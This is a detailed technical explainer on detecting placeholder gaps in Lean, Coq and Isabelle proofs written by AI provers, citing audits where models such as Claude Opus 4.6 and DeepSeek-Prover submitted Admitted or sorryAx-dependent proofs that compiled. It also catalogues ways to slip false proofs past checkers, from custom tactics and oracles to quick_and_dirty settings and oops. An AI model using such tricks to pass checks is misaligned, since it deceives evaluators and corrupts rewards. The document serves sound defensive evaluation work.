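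In the same sample, `verify_proof` never rejected a proof that Comparator accepted, so a pipeline could run `verify_proof` first and use Comparator only on the proofs that pass. This would have avoided well over 90% of the slow checks in the sample. Xin and colleagues likewise advise anyone who checks hostile or external code to add a strict checker on top.

### Valid proofs that fail

SafeVerify and `verify_proof` gave different results on 7 of the 999 requests that SafeVerify finished. In all seven, SafeVerify rejected a proof that `verify_proof` and Comparator accepted. These were about 12% of the 58 accepted proofs.

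The cause was how Lean names private declarations, which are helpers meant for use within a single file. Lean adds the file's module name to the stored name, so a private definition called `castForm` in the namespace `Paper` becomes `_private.Target.0.Paper.castForm` in the target and `_private.Submission.0.Paper.castForm` in the submission. SafeVerify looks for the first name in the submission, doesn't find it, and rejects the file even though the main theorem is fine. Target files for SafeVerify should avoid private declarations.

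SafeVerify and Comparator compare statements without simplifying them, so they reject a proof of 4 = n when the challenge is 2 + 2 = n, even though the kernel treats the two as the same. By default, `verify_proof` simplifies both statements first. Xin and colleagues switched this off for their comparison, so the agreement they report does not apply to the default setting.

Bugs caused some wrongful rejections. Before version 1.5.0, released in July 2026, `verify_proof` could misclassify theorems imported through Lean's module system as forbidden axioms, because a module receives only the statements of the theorems it imports.

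A `sorry` in an abandoned lemma that the target does not use should cause no problem for Comparator, which checks only the listed theorems and what they depend on. According to its documentation, SafeVerify checks the submission's theorems and definitions in general, so it may reject a file containing such a lemma.

Proofs written for an older version of Lean need a matching version of the checking tool. SafeVerify has separate branches for Lean 4.9.0, to check DeepSeek-Prover-V2's solutions, and for 4.14.0, 4.15.0 and 4.20.0, to check work by other provers. Comparator needs a version of its export program that matches the project's version of Lean, and its sandbox runs only on Linux. AXLE offers a range of recent Lean versions through one service.

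### When the submission must fill in a definition

Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, for example "find x such that x · x = 4". The challenge file then contains a definition with `sorry` as its value, and the submission must supply the value. All three comparison tools allow this, but none can check whether the answer is useful.

Comparator's documentation gives an example based on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers:

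```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The person who set this problem wants `ChallengeSolution` to be `True` or `False`. A submission can instead define it as `RiemannHypothesis` and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to itself. This proof has no gaps, uses no forbidden axiom and matches the challenge. The documentation therefore says a person or another program must always check the supplied definitions.

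In Comparator, the user has to list each such definition in the configuration file. SafeVerify has no list and lets the submission change any definition that depends on `sorry`. This can allow more changes than the author intended. If a finished function `g` calls an unfinished function `f`, then `g` also depends on `sorry`, and the submission is allowed to rewrite both.

### What Lean's manual recommends

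The Lean Language Reference for Lean 4.32 still groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For such proofs, its strongest recommendation is to write the challenge file in a trusted environment and run Comparator with an external checker, such as nanoda, enabled. An earlier edition recommended running Comparator with only Lean's own kernel because Comparator did not yet support others.

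The Lean Language Reference also says that this level of checking should be necessary only in "high risk scenarios". The earlier edition's examples were proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions, and the newer one adds unaligned AI. It is unclear whether a routine proof from an ordinary language model needs this checking, since it counts as malicious under the manual's definition but may not seem high-risk. It is reasonable to use Comparator whenever a proof will count towards a published result or a reward in training, because in both cases a model gains something from passing the check. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers runs Comparator on every submission, according to Lean's description.

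The manual lists what a user still has to trust after running Comparator, including the sandbox, the challenge file and the absence of a bug shared by all the checkers.

### The Collatz "disproof"

On 25 July 2026, a month after that edition, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, that exploited such bugs. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry` and needed no extra axiom, because a bug made the kernel itself accept a proof of `False`.

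Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. Lean's elaborator would have caught an error there, but a metaprogram could bypass it by sending the definition directly to the kernel. Replay missed the bug because it uses the same kernel, and Comparator did not catch it either, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026). Developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report on 28 July.

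The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had a different bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura thought that independent checking still worked, because the attack needed two separate bugs and the nanoda developers had already fixed theirs. He also reported that a search with an OpenAI cybersecurity model had since found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although those mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than a submitted proof.

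De Moura advises users who rely on two kernels to keep both up to date. The online version of Comparator now runs nanoda by default.

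## How are admit and Admitted found in Coq proofs?

Coq has no single axiom like Lean's `sorryAx` that a checker can search for, and its builds don't warn about unfinished proofs. A Coq checker therefore relies more on the list of axioms from the `Print Assumptions` command.

### Giving up a goal and giving up a proof

A half-finished proof often contains both `admit`, which gives up one goal, and `Admitted`, which turns the whole statement into an axiom:

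```coq
Theorem both : 1 + 1 = 2 /\ 2 + 2 = 5.
Proof.
  split.
  - reflexivity.
  - admit.
Admitted.
```

The tactic `split` divides the theorem into two goals. The script proves 1 + 1 = 2 and uses `admit` for 2 + 2 = 5. If the last line were `Qed`, Coq would not save the theorem.

Coq's manual describes each open goal as a hole in the proof term, so after `split` the term is `conj ?Goal ?Goal0`. `Qed` passes only a completed term to the kernel. `admit` removes a goal from the list of things to prove but, unlike Lean's `sorry`, leaves its hole empty, so a proof that uses it can't be closed with `Qed`.

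Automated provers also use `admit` as a debugging aid. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes Coq proofs and revises them after errors. Coq stops at the first error, so the agent comments out the rest of the faulty branch, inserts `all: admit.` and runs Coq again to find errors in later branches. Coq may report at the end that the proof is incomplete. The agent ignores this message because its own `admit` caused it.

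An author can get a gap past `Qed` with a custom tactic. Debian's *admit.v*, from its package of Coq's standard library, has only two lines:

```coq
Axiom proof_admitted : False.
Ltac admit := case proof_admitted.
```

`Ltac` defines a tactic. In a file that imports this one, `admit` proves any goal by case analysis on the supposed proof of `False`. Since `False` has no cases, nothing is left to prove, so the term is complete and `Qed` accepts it. If the tactic had a name such as `finish`, a word search of the main file would miss it, as happened with `finish_algebra` in Lean.

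### What a build prints

Zhou and colleagues point out that a normal Coq build does not report an error at `Admitted` or `Abort`. It prints no warning either, so turning warnings into errors, which catches `sorry` in Lean with `--wfail`, does not catch `Admitted`. An interactive session prints "helper is declared" after an admitted lemma named `helper`, but it prints the same message for an ordinary axiom.

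`Abort` leaves the theorem's name free, so a submission could state the target theorem, abandon its proof with `Abort`, and then prove a trivial theorem under the same name with `Qed`. The file would compile and contain the original statement word for word, and the trivial theorem would have a clean axiom listing. A checker therefore has to compare the statement Coq stored under that name with the target statement, because finding the target's text in the file is not enough.

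### The helper lemma in Coq

The two-theorem example from Lean looks like this in Coq:

```coq
Lemma helper : 2 + 2 = 5.
Proof.
Admitted.

Theorem main_result : 4 = 5.
Proof.
  exact helper.
Qed.

Print Assumptions main_result.
```

`Qed` accepts `main_result` because its proof term has no holes. It consists only of the name `helper`, which is now an axiom. The last line prints:

```text
Axioms:
helper : 2 + 2 = 5
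```

If the proof of `main_result` itself had ended with `Admitted`, the list would contain `main_result`. Coq prints "Closed under the global context" for a theorem that depends on no axioms.

`Print Assumptions` often reports no axioms for complete Coq proofs, because Coq's core logic needs none. *Re-Ordering the Generalized Hofstadter Functions G, H, and Beyond* (2026), a mathematics paper with a Coq formalisation, states that its proofs use no axioms and that readers can confirm this with `Print Assumptions`.

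### Why the list needs an allowlist

Rejecting every proof that depends on an axiom would be too strict. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 work on the 2025 Putnam competition problems in Coq. It solved ten problems, five of them without axioms. The other five proofs relied on standard axioms for classical logic or the real numbers, so a checker that allowed no axioms would have rejected them.

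Legitimate axioms and admitted lemmas appear in the same list. For example, a theorem might produce this output:

```text
Axioms:
classic : forall P : Prop, P \/ ~ P
sum_bound : forall n : nat, sum n <= n * n
```

`classic` is the law of excluded middle from Coq's standard library, while `sum_bound` is a lemma the author never proved. Coq does not mark which one came from `Admitted`. A person might guess from the statements, but a program needs a list of permitted names.

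Coq leaves out the file and module parts of a name when it can, so a submission could call its own false lemma `classic` and have it mistaken for the library axiom of that name. A careful checker therefore compares the full name and the statement with those in the library.

The listing has also included axioms that a proof did not use. In one GitHub bug report, Coq 8.8.1 listed an axiom for a term that version 8.8.0 had correctly reported as having none. An error like this makes a checker reject a good proof, which is less serious than accepting a bad one.

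### Disabled safety checks

A Coq file can also switch off some of the kernel's checks. For example, Coq normally rejects recursive functions unless it can see that they terminate. With that check off, a function that calls itself forever can prove anything:

```coq
Unset Guard Checking.
Fixpoint loop (n : nat) : False := loop n.

Theorem anything : 2 + 2 = 5.
Proof.
  exfalso. exact (loop 0).
Qed.
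```

This file contains no axiom and no `Admitted`, but `Print Assumptions anything` lists `loop` under "Axioms" and says it "is assumed to be guarded". `Print Assumptions` also reports types that skipped the positivity check, which blocks certain paradoxical self-references, and declarations that Coq accepted with universe checking off.

The command-line option `-type-in-type` turns off the universe hierarchy for a whole run. The Rocq manual (Rocq is Coq's new name) warns that this makes the logic inconsistent. OCaml's *package coq-serapi* documents a machine-readable version of the assumptions report, which has fields for axioms, variables and this setting.

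A script that reads only lines of the form `name : statement` would miss the message about `loop`. It is safer to reject any output the script does not recognise.

### What coqchk adds

`coqchk`, now called `rocqchk`, is a separate program that rechecks Coq's compiled `.vo` files. According to Rocq's manual, it type-checks everything in these files and in the files they depend on.

Running `coqchk` protects against faults that `Print Assumptions` may miss. Coq can load plugins, which are OCaml code that runs inside the main program and could save an invalid proof or change what Coq prints. `coqchk` is a separate program that does not run plugins.

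But `coqchk` does not return an error for an admitted lemma. Arch Linux's *COQCHK(1)* says it returns an error code for problems such as missing libraries, corrupted content and type-checking failures. An axiom with a well-formed statement is none of these, so the file with `helper` and `main_result` passes.

With the option `-o`, the checker also prints a summary of every assumption in the files it loaded. Unlike `Print Assumptions`, the summary does not show which theorem uses which axiom. It includes admitted lemmas that nothing uses and axioms from imported libraries that the target does not need. The summary is therefore useful as a cross-check but a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a particular theorem.

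Another `coqchk` option, `-admit`, skips checking a module and its dependencies, usually because the user has already checked them. It is unrelated to the `admit` tactic. The manual warns that this is less secure, since someone could replace the compiled files after the earlier check. A checker for untrusted submissions should not use the option on any file the submission could have changed.

The table shows what these checks find in a project that compiles normally.

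| Case | Word search of the submitted file | `Print Assumptions` on the target | `coqchk` exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted helper in the same file | Catches it | Lists the helper | Success |
| Admitted helper in an imported file | Misses it | Lists the helper | Success |
| Imported tactic `finish`, based on an axiom of `False` | Misses it | Lists the axiom | Success |
| Target closed with `Abort` | Catches it if the list includes `Abort` | Error, because the theorem does not exist | Success |
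| Termination check switched off | Misses it unless the list includes the command | Reports the function | Success |
| Invalid proof saved by a plugin | Misses it unless the list includes the command that loads plugins | May report nothing | Failure |

### Quick builds that skip proofs

With the option `-vos`, Coq compiles a file without checking proofs that end in `Qed` or `Admitted`, and saves the statements in a `.vos` file. This lets someone start work on one file without waiting for the proofs in the files it imports.

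Suppose `Tools.v` states that 2 + 2 = 5 and offers `reflexivity`, which cannot prove it, followed by `Qed`. An ordinary build fails, but a `-vos` build succeeds because Coq never runs the tactic. (Inside a section, which is a block of a file with shared assumptions, Coq skips a proof only if the author has declared which assumptions it uses.)

The related option `-vok` checks all the proofs in a file but loads `.vos` files for its imports. If `Main.v` uses the false lemma from `Tools.v`, `Main.v` passes under `-vok` even though Coq has not checked the lemma's proof. The error appears only when Coq checks `Tools.v` too.

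Rocq's manual says that these quick builds are for development only and that users still need to check every file by producing ordinary `.vo` files. One reason is that `-vos` collects fewer constraints on universe levels. `coqchk` accepts only `.vo` files, so it cannot recheck the output of a quick build. A script must also check that any `.vo` files it finds were built from the current source.

### Fourteen proofs with Admitted

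Before the Putnam experiment, Baudart and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the Coq version of miniF2F's 244 test problems. Its only tool was the Coq compiler. The team checked the results by hand and found 198 correct proofs. Another 20 compiled without errors but were invalid. Of these, 14 used `Admitted` and 6 redefined a type to get around the theorem's statement.

If the team had counted these files as successes, the score would have been 89% instead of 81%. The paper does not report whether the model presented the 14 as finished, or whether it admitted the main theorem or only a helper lemma. Some may have been honest records of unfinished work, but a reward based on compilation would have treated them all as correct.

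The team then built a tool, `rocq_verify`. It puts the model's code inside a module, a named block that keeps its definitions separate from the rest of the file. It restates the original theorem outside the module and tries to prove it by applying the model's theorem. It also compares the axioms with an allowlist.

Restating the theorem outside the module catches redefined types, because the original statement still uses the original types. Baudart and colleagues say the module also prevents the use of `Admitted`, but it could not do this alone, because Coq can apply a theorem admitted inside a module as it would any other theorem. The allowlist has to catch the admitted theorem.

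The method rejected valid proofs for two Putnam problems, A3 and B1. Both involved newly defined types, and Coq treats a type defined inside the module as different from an identical one outside. The team later added a second procedure for these cases. An earlier proof of A3 used no axioms but exploited a flaw in the formal statement, under which a player could win a game by never moving.

### How other evaluations check for gaps

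In *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026) used a longer series of checks. They gave six models one attempt each at 100 theorems from real Coq projects. Each model wrote only the text between `Proof.` and `Qed.`, and the program supplied those two commands.

A fixed `Qed` catches a plain `admit` but not every gap. Suppose a model returns this text:

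```coq
Admitted.
Lemma filler : True.
Proof.
  exact I.
```

`Admitted` closes the target theorem and the program's `Qed` then closes `filler`, so the file compiles with the target as an axiom. Two checks that Ryan and colleagues ran would have caught this: a scan of the code for seven banned commands, including `Admitted`, `Axiom` and the command that loads plugins, and `Print Assumptions` with a list of permitted axioms. They also ran `coqchk` and repeated the checks on every accepted proof in a fresh container, partly to rule out leftover compiled files.

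Twenty-one of the 600 attempts passed. The paper has a category for proofs with unauthorised assumptions but does not report how many attempts fell into it. Many of the failures it describes were truncated answers or syntax errors.

Zhou and colleagues' checks are less strict. They require that the project builds and that the target's statement has not changed. They also search the target file, ignoring comments and strings, for commands that skip proofs, and the whole project for "axiom-like declarations" added by the agent. Their agent passed these checks on 91 of 100 theorems in a single run, but the paper does not report how many proofs were rejected for using `Admitted`.

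The paper does not mention `Print Assumptions` or specify whether an admitted lemma in another file counts as an axiom-like declaration. If such lemmas don't count, the agent could put one in an imported file and cite it in the target proof. This is less likely because the agent had instructions to work in the target file and not to use `Admitted`. Listing the proof's axioms would rule it out if the checker compared the list with the axioms the project already used.

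Some papers describe success in terms of goals or tactics. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) says a theorem is proved once all its subgoals are resolved. *RocqStar* (2025) has a tool that distinguishes a proof with errors from one that runs without errors but does not fully solve the goal. In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), a successful proof is a sequence of tactics that Coq can replay.

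These descriptions do not by themselves exclude `admit`. A goal given up with `admit` is no longer open, so a program that counts only open goals could report success. Replaying the tactics and ending with `Qed` would expose the unproved goal.

*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) allows `Admitted` while its agents work. The agents write a program and its correctness proof together, and Coq checks each partial version. If the number of unfinished proofs stops falling, the system goes back to an earlier version. Once no `Admitted` remains, an audit checks that the result is fully verified and not trivial.

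Their introductory example is a simple counter whose specification uses the word `Axiom` for properties that the finished program must prove, so a word search that banned `Axiom` would reject a legitimate file. The partial program uses `Admitted` in place of the function that increments the counter. An axiom listing would show this gap as `inc : t -> t`, which means only that some function of that type is assumed to exist. The entry looks harmless, but the program is still missing the function.

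## How are sorry and oops found in Isabelle proofs?

By default, an Isabelle build stops with an error at `sorry`, whereas a Lean build only prints a warning and a Coq build accepts `Admitted` without one. But a submission can turn this check off, and the check does not cover `oops`, which abandons a proof without producing a theorem.

### A theorem from an oracle

Isabelle represents a theorem as a value of type `thm` in ML, the programming language of its kernel. Code normally creates a theorem only by applying the kernel's inference rules to earlier ones. An oracle is a function that turns a proposition into a theorem without using those rules.

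Oracles let Isabelle use external reasoners such as model checkers and computer algebra systems (Wenzel, 2025, *The Isabelle/Isar Reference Manual*). Isabelle guarantees only that an oracle's proposition is well formed, and it records that the theorem came from an oracle. Wenzel warns that declaring an oracle amounts to declaring infinitely many axioms.

`sorry` relies on an oracle called `Pure.skip_proof`. Whether `sorry` replaces the proof of a whole theorem or of one intermediate claim, Isabelle marks the finished theorem, and every theorem derived from it, as depending on the oracle.

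The two-theorem example looks like this in Isabelle:

```isabelle
theory Submission
  imports Main
begin

lemma helper: "(2::nat) + 2 = 5"
  sorry

theorem main_result: "(4::nat) = 5"
  using helper by simp

thm_oracles main_result

end
```

The annotation `::nat` marks the numerals as natural numbers. Isabelle accepts both theorems in an interactive session. The simplifier, `simp`, simplifies `helper` to 4 = 5, which is false, and anything follows from a false statement.

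The last command is Isabelle's counterpart to an axiom listing. It follows all of a theorem's dependencies, direct and indirect, and prints the oracles it finds. According to the code in wenzelm (2019), *added command 'thm_oracles'*, the output starts with the heading "oracles:", followed by the name of each oracle. For `main_result`, it should look like this:

```text
oracles:
  skip_proof
```

Isabelle may also print the proposition that the oracle asserted, but only if it was recording enough detail about proofs at the time. If a theorem uses no oracle, Isabelle prints only the heading. As in Lean, the output does not show which lemma contains the gap.

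Users have also written their own tests. Kubota posted a command, `check_sorry`, that collects a theorem's oracles and looks for `Pure.skip_proof`. If it finds that name, it marks the text in the editor with "Proof arises from sorry oracle!" This helps an author, but a grading script would need a version that raises an error, because a mark in the editor does not make a build fail.

### What a batch build rejects

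The command `isabelle build` runs non-interactively on sessions, which are collections of theories (Isabelle's source files). According to Wenzel's manual, `sorry` works only in interactive development or when the option `quick_and_dirty` is on. The option is off by default, so `isabelle build` fails on the example at `helper`.

As long as the option stays off, any ordinary `sorry` makes the build fail, even one in an abandoned lemma that the target theorem does not use.

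A submission can turn it on in several places. Every session has an entry in a file called `ROOT`, which lists its theories and may set options for all of them or for some. Isabelle's system manual adds that a session's options do not carry over to sessions built on top of it. An author can therefore put the gap in one session and the main theorem in another:

```text
session Helpers in helpers = HOL +
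  options [quick_and_dirty]
  theories Tools

session Submission = Helpers +
  theories Main_Result
```

If `Tools` contains `helper` with its `sorry`, the first session builds because of the option. The second session contains no `sorry` and builds under the default settings. Someone who inspected only the second entry would see nothing unusual, although `thm_oracles main_result` would still list the oracle.

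Theory files may also be able to change `quick_and_dirty`, since the manual's source describes it as an attribute, a kind of setting that theories can declare for themselves. If so, a submission could include the line `declare [[quick_and_dirty = true]]` and use `sorry` below it. This is similar to switching off `warn.sorry` in a Lean file, except that the Isabelle line turns an error into a success.

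Evaluators can also lose the protection by accident. They might pass `-o quick_and_dirty` to the build so that it accepts partial proofs, then forget to remove it for the final check. Or they might send each proof to a running interactive session to avoid a separate build. An interactive session accepts `sorry` regardless of how the option is set, so a proof that produces no errors may still be incomplete.

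### False alarms in quick_and_dirty mode

A strict build is better than leaving `quick_and_dirty` on and searching for the oracle afterwards, because the search can flag a complete proof. A user in Isabelle's chat archive tried this with a function that always returns 0 and a theorem that its values at 5 and 7 are equal. The automatic method `auto` proved the theorem completely, but the user's test, which called the ML function `Thm_Deps.has_skip_proof`, reported a skipped proof during the build, though not in an interactive session. According to the thread, `quick_and_dirty` also makes Isabelle save time by assuming some facts about new datatypes and functions instead of proving them. The only remedy the thread offers is to disable the option locally.

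In this mode, the `skip_proof` mark may come from the author's `sorry` or from one of Isabelle's own shortcuts. Many proofs define a function or a datatype, which can trigger these shortcuts, so a checker that rejected every marked theorem could reject many good proofs. It is better to allow `sorry` while a model is drafting and then rebuild the finished proof with this mode off.

### Skipping every proof

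A related option, `skip_proofs`, makes Isabelle skip the proofs in a theory as if each were a `sorry`. It is also off by default. Under this option, a submission could contain the following lemma:

```isabelle
lemma helper: "(2::nat) + 2 = 5"
  by simp
```

An ordinary build fails because `simp` cannot prove a false equation. With `skip_proofs` on, Isabelle adds the lemma to the theory without running `simp`. A search for `sorry` finds nothing because the author did not write one. Coq's quick `-vos` builds skip proofs in a similar way, but Isabelle's options file describes `skip_proofs` as an "implicit 'sorry'", so the lemma should carry the same mark that `sorry` leaves and be detectable with `thm_oracles`.

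Makarius Wenzel gave examples of how to set the option. It can go in the `ROOT` file, for a whole session or for selected theories, or on the command line as `isabelle build -o skip_proofs`. Evaluators should therefore replace the submission's `ROOT` file with their own, which removes both options. They still have to check for settings inside the theories.

### Other oracles and new axioms

An author who wants to avoid the name `skip_proof` can define another oracle in one line:

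```isabelle
oracle routine = ‹fn ct => ct›
```

The ML function returns whatever proposition it receives, and Isabelle turns the result into a theorem. The author can then call `routine` from ML code or wrap it in a proof method with a harmless name. This does not require `quick_and_dirty`, because oracles are a normal part of Isabelle. A test for `Pure.skip_proof` alone, such as Kubota's, would miss this oracle. `thm_oracles` lists `routine` by name, so checking its output against an allowlist of oracles would catch it.

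ML code can also use the `sorry` machinery directly, without the word `sorry` appearing in the source. Wenzel's *Pure/Isar/skip_proof.ML*, an old version of the module behind `sorry`, provides the function `make_thm`, which makes a theorem from a proposition, and `cheat_tac`, a tactic for skipping a goal.

`thm_oracles` has a more serious limitation, because it lists oracles and not axioms. An author can assume the missing lemma like this:

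```isabelle
axiomatization where
  routine: "(2::nat) + 2 = 5"

theorem main_result: "(4::nat) = 5"
  using routine by simp
```

If a theory declares `routine` as an axiom and uses it to prove `main_result`, the theory still builds under the default options, and `thm_oracles main_result` prints an empty list. In Lean or Coq, an axiom listing for `main_result` would include `routine`. A checker for Isabelle therefore needs a separate rule against new axioms.

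The simplest rule is to ban the word `axiomatization`, but ML code can also add axioms. A theory can define new commands in ML, as Kubota's does with `check_sorry`, and such a command could declare an axiom under any name. Proofs of competition problems rarely need ML, so an evaluation can usually ban ML and new commands without losing many good proofs. A library of software proofs may need both, in which case a person has to read the code.

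### Abandoned proofs

`oops` ends a proof attempt and returns to the top level of the theory. Unlike `sorry`, it ignores the structure of the proof, so an author can use it in the middle of a nested argument and drop the entire theorem. No theorem enters the theory, so there is no oracle to record. Wenzel's manual describes its purpose as showing partial or even wrong proofs in a document "in a logically sound manner".

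A batch build accepts `oops` without `quick_and_dirty`:

```isabelle
theorem main_result: "(4::nat) = 5"
  oops
```

The build succeeds and the file contains the target statement word for word, but `main_result` does not exist. The build would fail if a later theorem cited it, but usually nothing cites the main theorem of a submission. As with DeepSeek's faulty Lean proofs, only a check that looks for the theorem by name will detect the problem. The name also remains free for another theorem, as it does after Coq's `Abort`.

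Proof steps before `oops` must still succeed in a batch build. Buday (2016) wanted to include failed proof attempts in a document. In the editor, `oops` recovered from the error and the rest of the theory continued, but `isabelle build` stopped at the failed step, even with `quick_and_dirty` on. A generated proof with a failing tactic before `oops` would therefore fail the build, while one containing only `oops` would pass.

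A reader of the finished document may not notice the abandoned proof. Isabelle can typeset a theory as a PDF, and according to the manual, an author can easily adapt the LaTeX macros to print an ellipsis in place of `oops`.

The target can also be missing because Isabelle never processed its theory. A build ignores files that no session includes through its `ROOT` entry or an import. The `ROOT` file can also make a group of theories conditional on an environment variable, and Isabelle skips them if the variable is undefined or empty. This option is useful for theories that need extra software, but a submission could name a variable that nobody will set.

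The table compares three checks. The build uses whatever settings the submission supplies, and `thm_oracles` runs in a session that loaded the submission with the same settings.

| Case | Search of the submitted file for `sorry` | Batch build | `thm_oracles` on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in a helper lemma | Catches it | Fails | Lists `skip_proof` |
| `sorry` in an imported theory | Misses it | Fails | Lists `skip_proof` |
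| `sorry` with `quick_and_dirty` on | Catches it | Succeeds | Lists `skip_proof` |
| False lemma with `skip_proofs` on | Misses it | Succeeds | Lists `skip_proof` |
| Lemma from a custom oracle | Misses it | Succeeds | Lists the custom oracle |
| Lemma declared as an axiom | Misses it | Succeeds | Lists nothing |
| Target closed with `oops` | Misses it | Succeeds, unless an earlier step fails | Error, because the theorem does not exist |

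### What the Archive of Formal Proofs requires

The Archive of Formal Proofs is a refereed online collection of Isabelle developments. The mandatory style rules on its *Entry Submission* page forbid `sorry`, as well as `smt_oracle`, which makes Isabelle trust an external solver's answer without reconstructing the proof. They also forbid `sledgehammer`, which uses external provers to search for proofs. `sledgehammer` leaves no gap, but a finished entry should contain the proof it found instead of the search command.

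A linter (an automatic style checker) checks for most violations of the rules. Authors must also include every theory file in at least one session, so that no file is left out of the build, and test the entry with a build command that leaves `quick_and_dirty` off. Human referees then read the submission.

The rules do not name `oops`, `axiomatization` or `quick_and_dirty`. This is reasonable for a refereed archive, since all three have legitimate uses. For example, authors may include calls to `nitpick`, which searches for counterexamples, and they will normally end a proof attempt with `oops` once they have shown the statement is false. The referee can see whether the entry proves the theorems in its abstract. An automatic evaluation that applied only the written rules would miss a target theorem closed with `oops`.

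### A check in a separate theory

An evaluation can test for existence, the right statement and the absence of oracles in one short theory that the model cannot edit:

```isabelle
theory Check
  imports Submission
begin

theorem check: "(4::nat) = 5"
  by (fact main_result)

ML ‹
  if null (Thm_Deps.all_oracles [@{thm check}]) then ()
  else error "target depends on an oracle"
›

end
```

The method `fact` succeeds only if the goal is an instance of the theorem given as its argument. If the submission closed `main_result` with `oops`, the name is undefined and the build fails. If it proved `True` under that name, or added an assumption to the theorem, `fact` fails because the statements do not match. The ML code then collects all the oracles behind the result. According to Isabelle's implementation manual (2019), `Thm_Deps.all_oracles` covers indirect dependencies too. With `quick_and_dirty`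 off, a proof by ordinary inference should give an empty list.

`Check` imports the submission's notation and definitions, so a submission could change the meaning of the statement in `Check` by redefining a symbol. The problem setter can prevent this by defining the target proposition in a separate theory that does not import the submission. `Check` also inherits the submission's ML definitions, which could include a fake `Thm_Deps` whose `all_oracles` function always returns an empty list. It does not detect new axioms either. The test is therefore suitable only if the evaluation already bans ML code, new commands and `axiomatization` in submissions.

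## How many accepted machine proofs turned out to rest on placeholders?

Nobody has a figure for machine-written proofs in general. In the worst published case for Lean, a prover seemed to have solved 18 problems, but its proofs for eight of them (44%) depended on `sorryAx`. The same audit found no such cases for another prover on the same problems. The rate depends heavily on the model, the difficulty of the problems and the check used to accept the proofs.

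### An axiom listing for every compiled proof

The 44% comes from *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), which tested a new way of searching for proofs. Vamshi and Yang used three provers with 7 or 8 billion parameters each: DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a small version of Kimina-Prover. The problems came from PutnamBench, the miniF2F test set and two physics benchmarks, LeanPhysBench and PhysLeandata. The Kimina Lean Server, which runs many copies of the REPL at once, compiled each attempt and checked it for `sorry`.

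Vamshi and Yang then added `#print axioms` to the end of every accepted proof and recompiled it. They stopped counting any proof whose theorem depended on `sorryAx`. They also looked for the signs described in DeepSeek's own report, `apply?` and certain lemmas about `Cardinal`, but did not reject a proof for containing them. When a proof with a suspicious passage depended on `sorryAx`, they deleted the passage and checked that the rest no longer compiled.

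The table shows what happened to the scores of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench's 659 problems.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Without the audit, the experiment would have supported some wrong conclusions. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model appeared to beat Goedel-Prover-V2-8B by 44 problems to 36, but after the audit it trailed 25 to 36. The unaudited scores also overstated the benefit of extra attempts: going from 32 to 128 with plain sampling raised the DeepSeek model's score by five before the audit and by one after it.

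The other two provers had no accepted proofs that depended on `sorryAx` on any benchmark. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B is the more informative comparison because Vamshi and Yang give no PutnamBench score for Kimina-Prover. But there are only 36 solved problems. If they were a random sample of the model's accepted solutions, finding no such proofs among them would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 8%.

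DeepSeek's model also had no false successes on the other three benchmarks. On PhysLeandata, it wrote the suspicious patterns for only one of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model was too weak in formal physics to build a proof around the trick. That may be right, but they also allowed only 16 attempts per physics problem, so the model had fewer chances to produce it.

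The audited scores may still be slightly too high. Vamshi and Yang removed a proof only if it depended on `sorryAx`, so one that relied on a custom axiom instead would still have counted. They also do not say how they treated theorems that `#print axioms` could not find. They acknowledge that the audit does not check whether a proof means what it should, and that they took their list of suspicious patterns from earlier work because they are not Lean experts.

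### Did the tree search produce the false proofs?

Tree search gave more than twice as many false solutions as plain sampling at both budgets (11 against 4, and 19 against 8). The search itself could plausibly have made false solutions more likely.

In plain sampling, the prover writes 32 or 128 separate proofs of a problem. In the tree search, the model first plans a proof in English, one step at a time. In each of four rounds, the program picks a partial plan and adds four possible next steps. The model then writes two or eight complete Lean proofs for each step. The program scores a step by the share of its proofs that the server accepts, plus a rating from a language model, and uses the scores to decide which plan to extend. A proof that the server wrongly accepted therefore raised its plan's score as much as a valid one did.

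Vamshi and Yang accept that the search could increase the number of false proofs from a model that already writes them, but they don't attribute the counts to the search. The search introduced no new trick, and plain sampling from the same model also produced false proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B went through the same search and produced no false proofs.

The numbers mostly support them. With 128 attempts, tree search gave 2.4 times as many false solutions as plain sampling, but it also gave 2.5 times as many genuine ones (25 against 10). The share removed was almost the same. With 32 attempts, false solutions rose faster than genuine ones, but that difference comes from a handful of problems in single runs. (Vamshi and Yang averaged their miniF2F scores over five runs but ran PutnamBench only once for each setting.)

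A better test would repeat the search with the axiom listing built into the score, so that a false proof scores zero. This would also show how many problems the search can solve when it doesn't waste attempts on plans that only seemed to work. The audited score of 25 may understate that number, because the audit removed false proofs only after the search had finished.

### The puzzle of Lean 4.15.0

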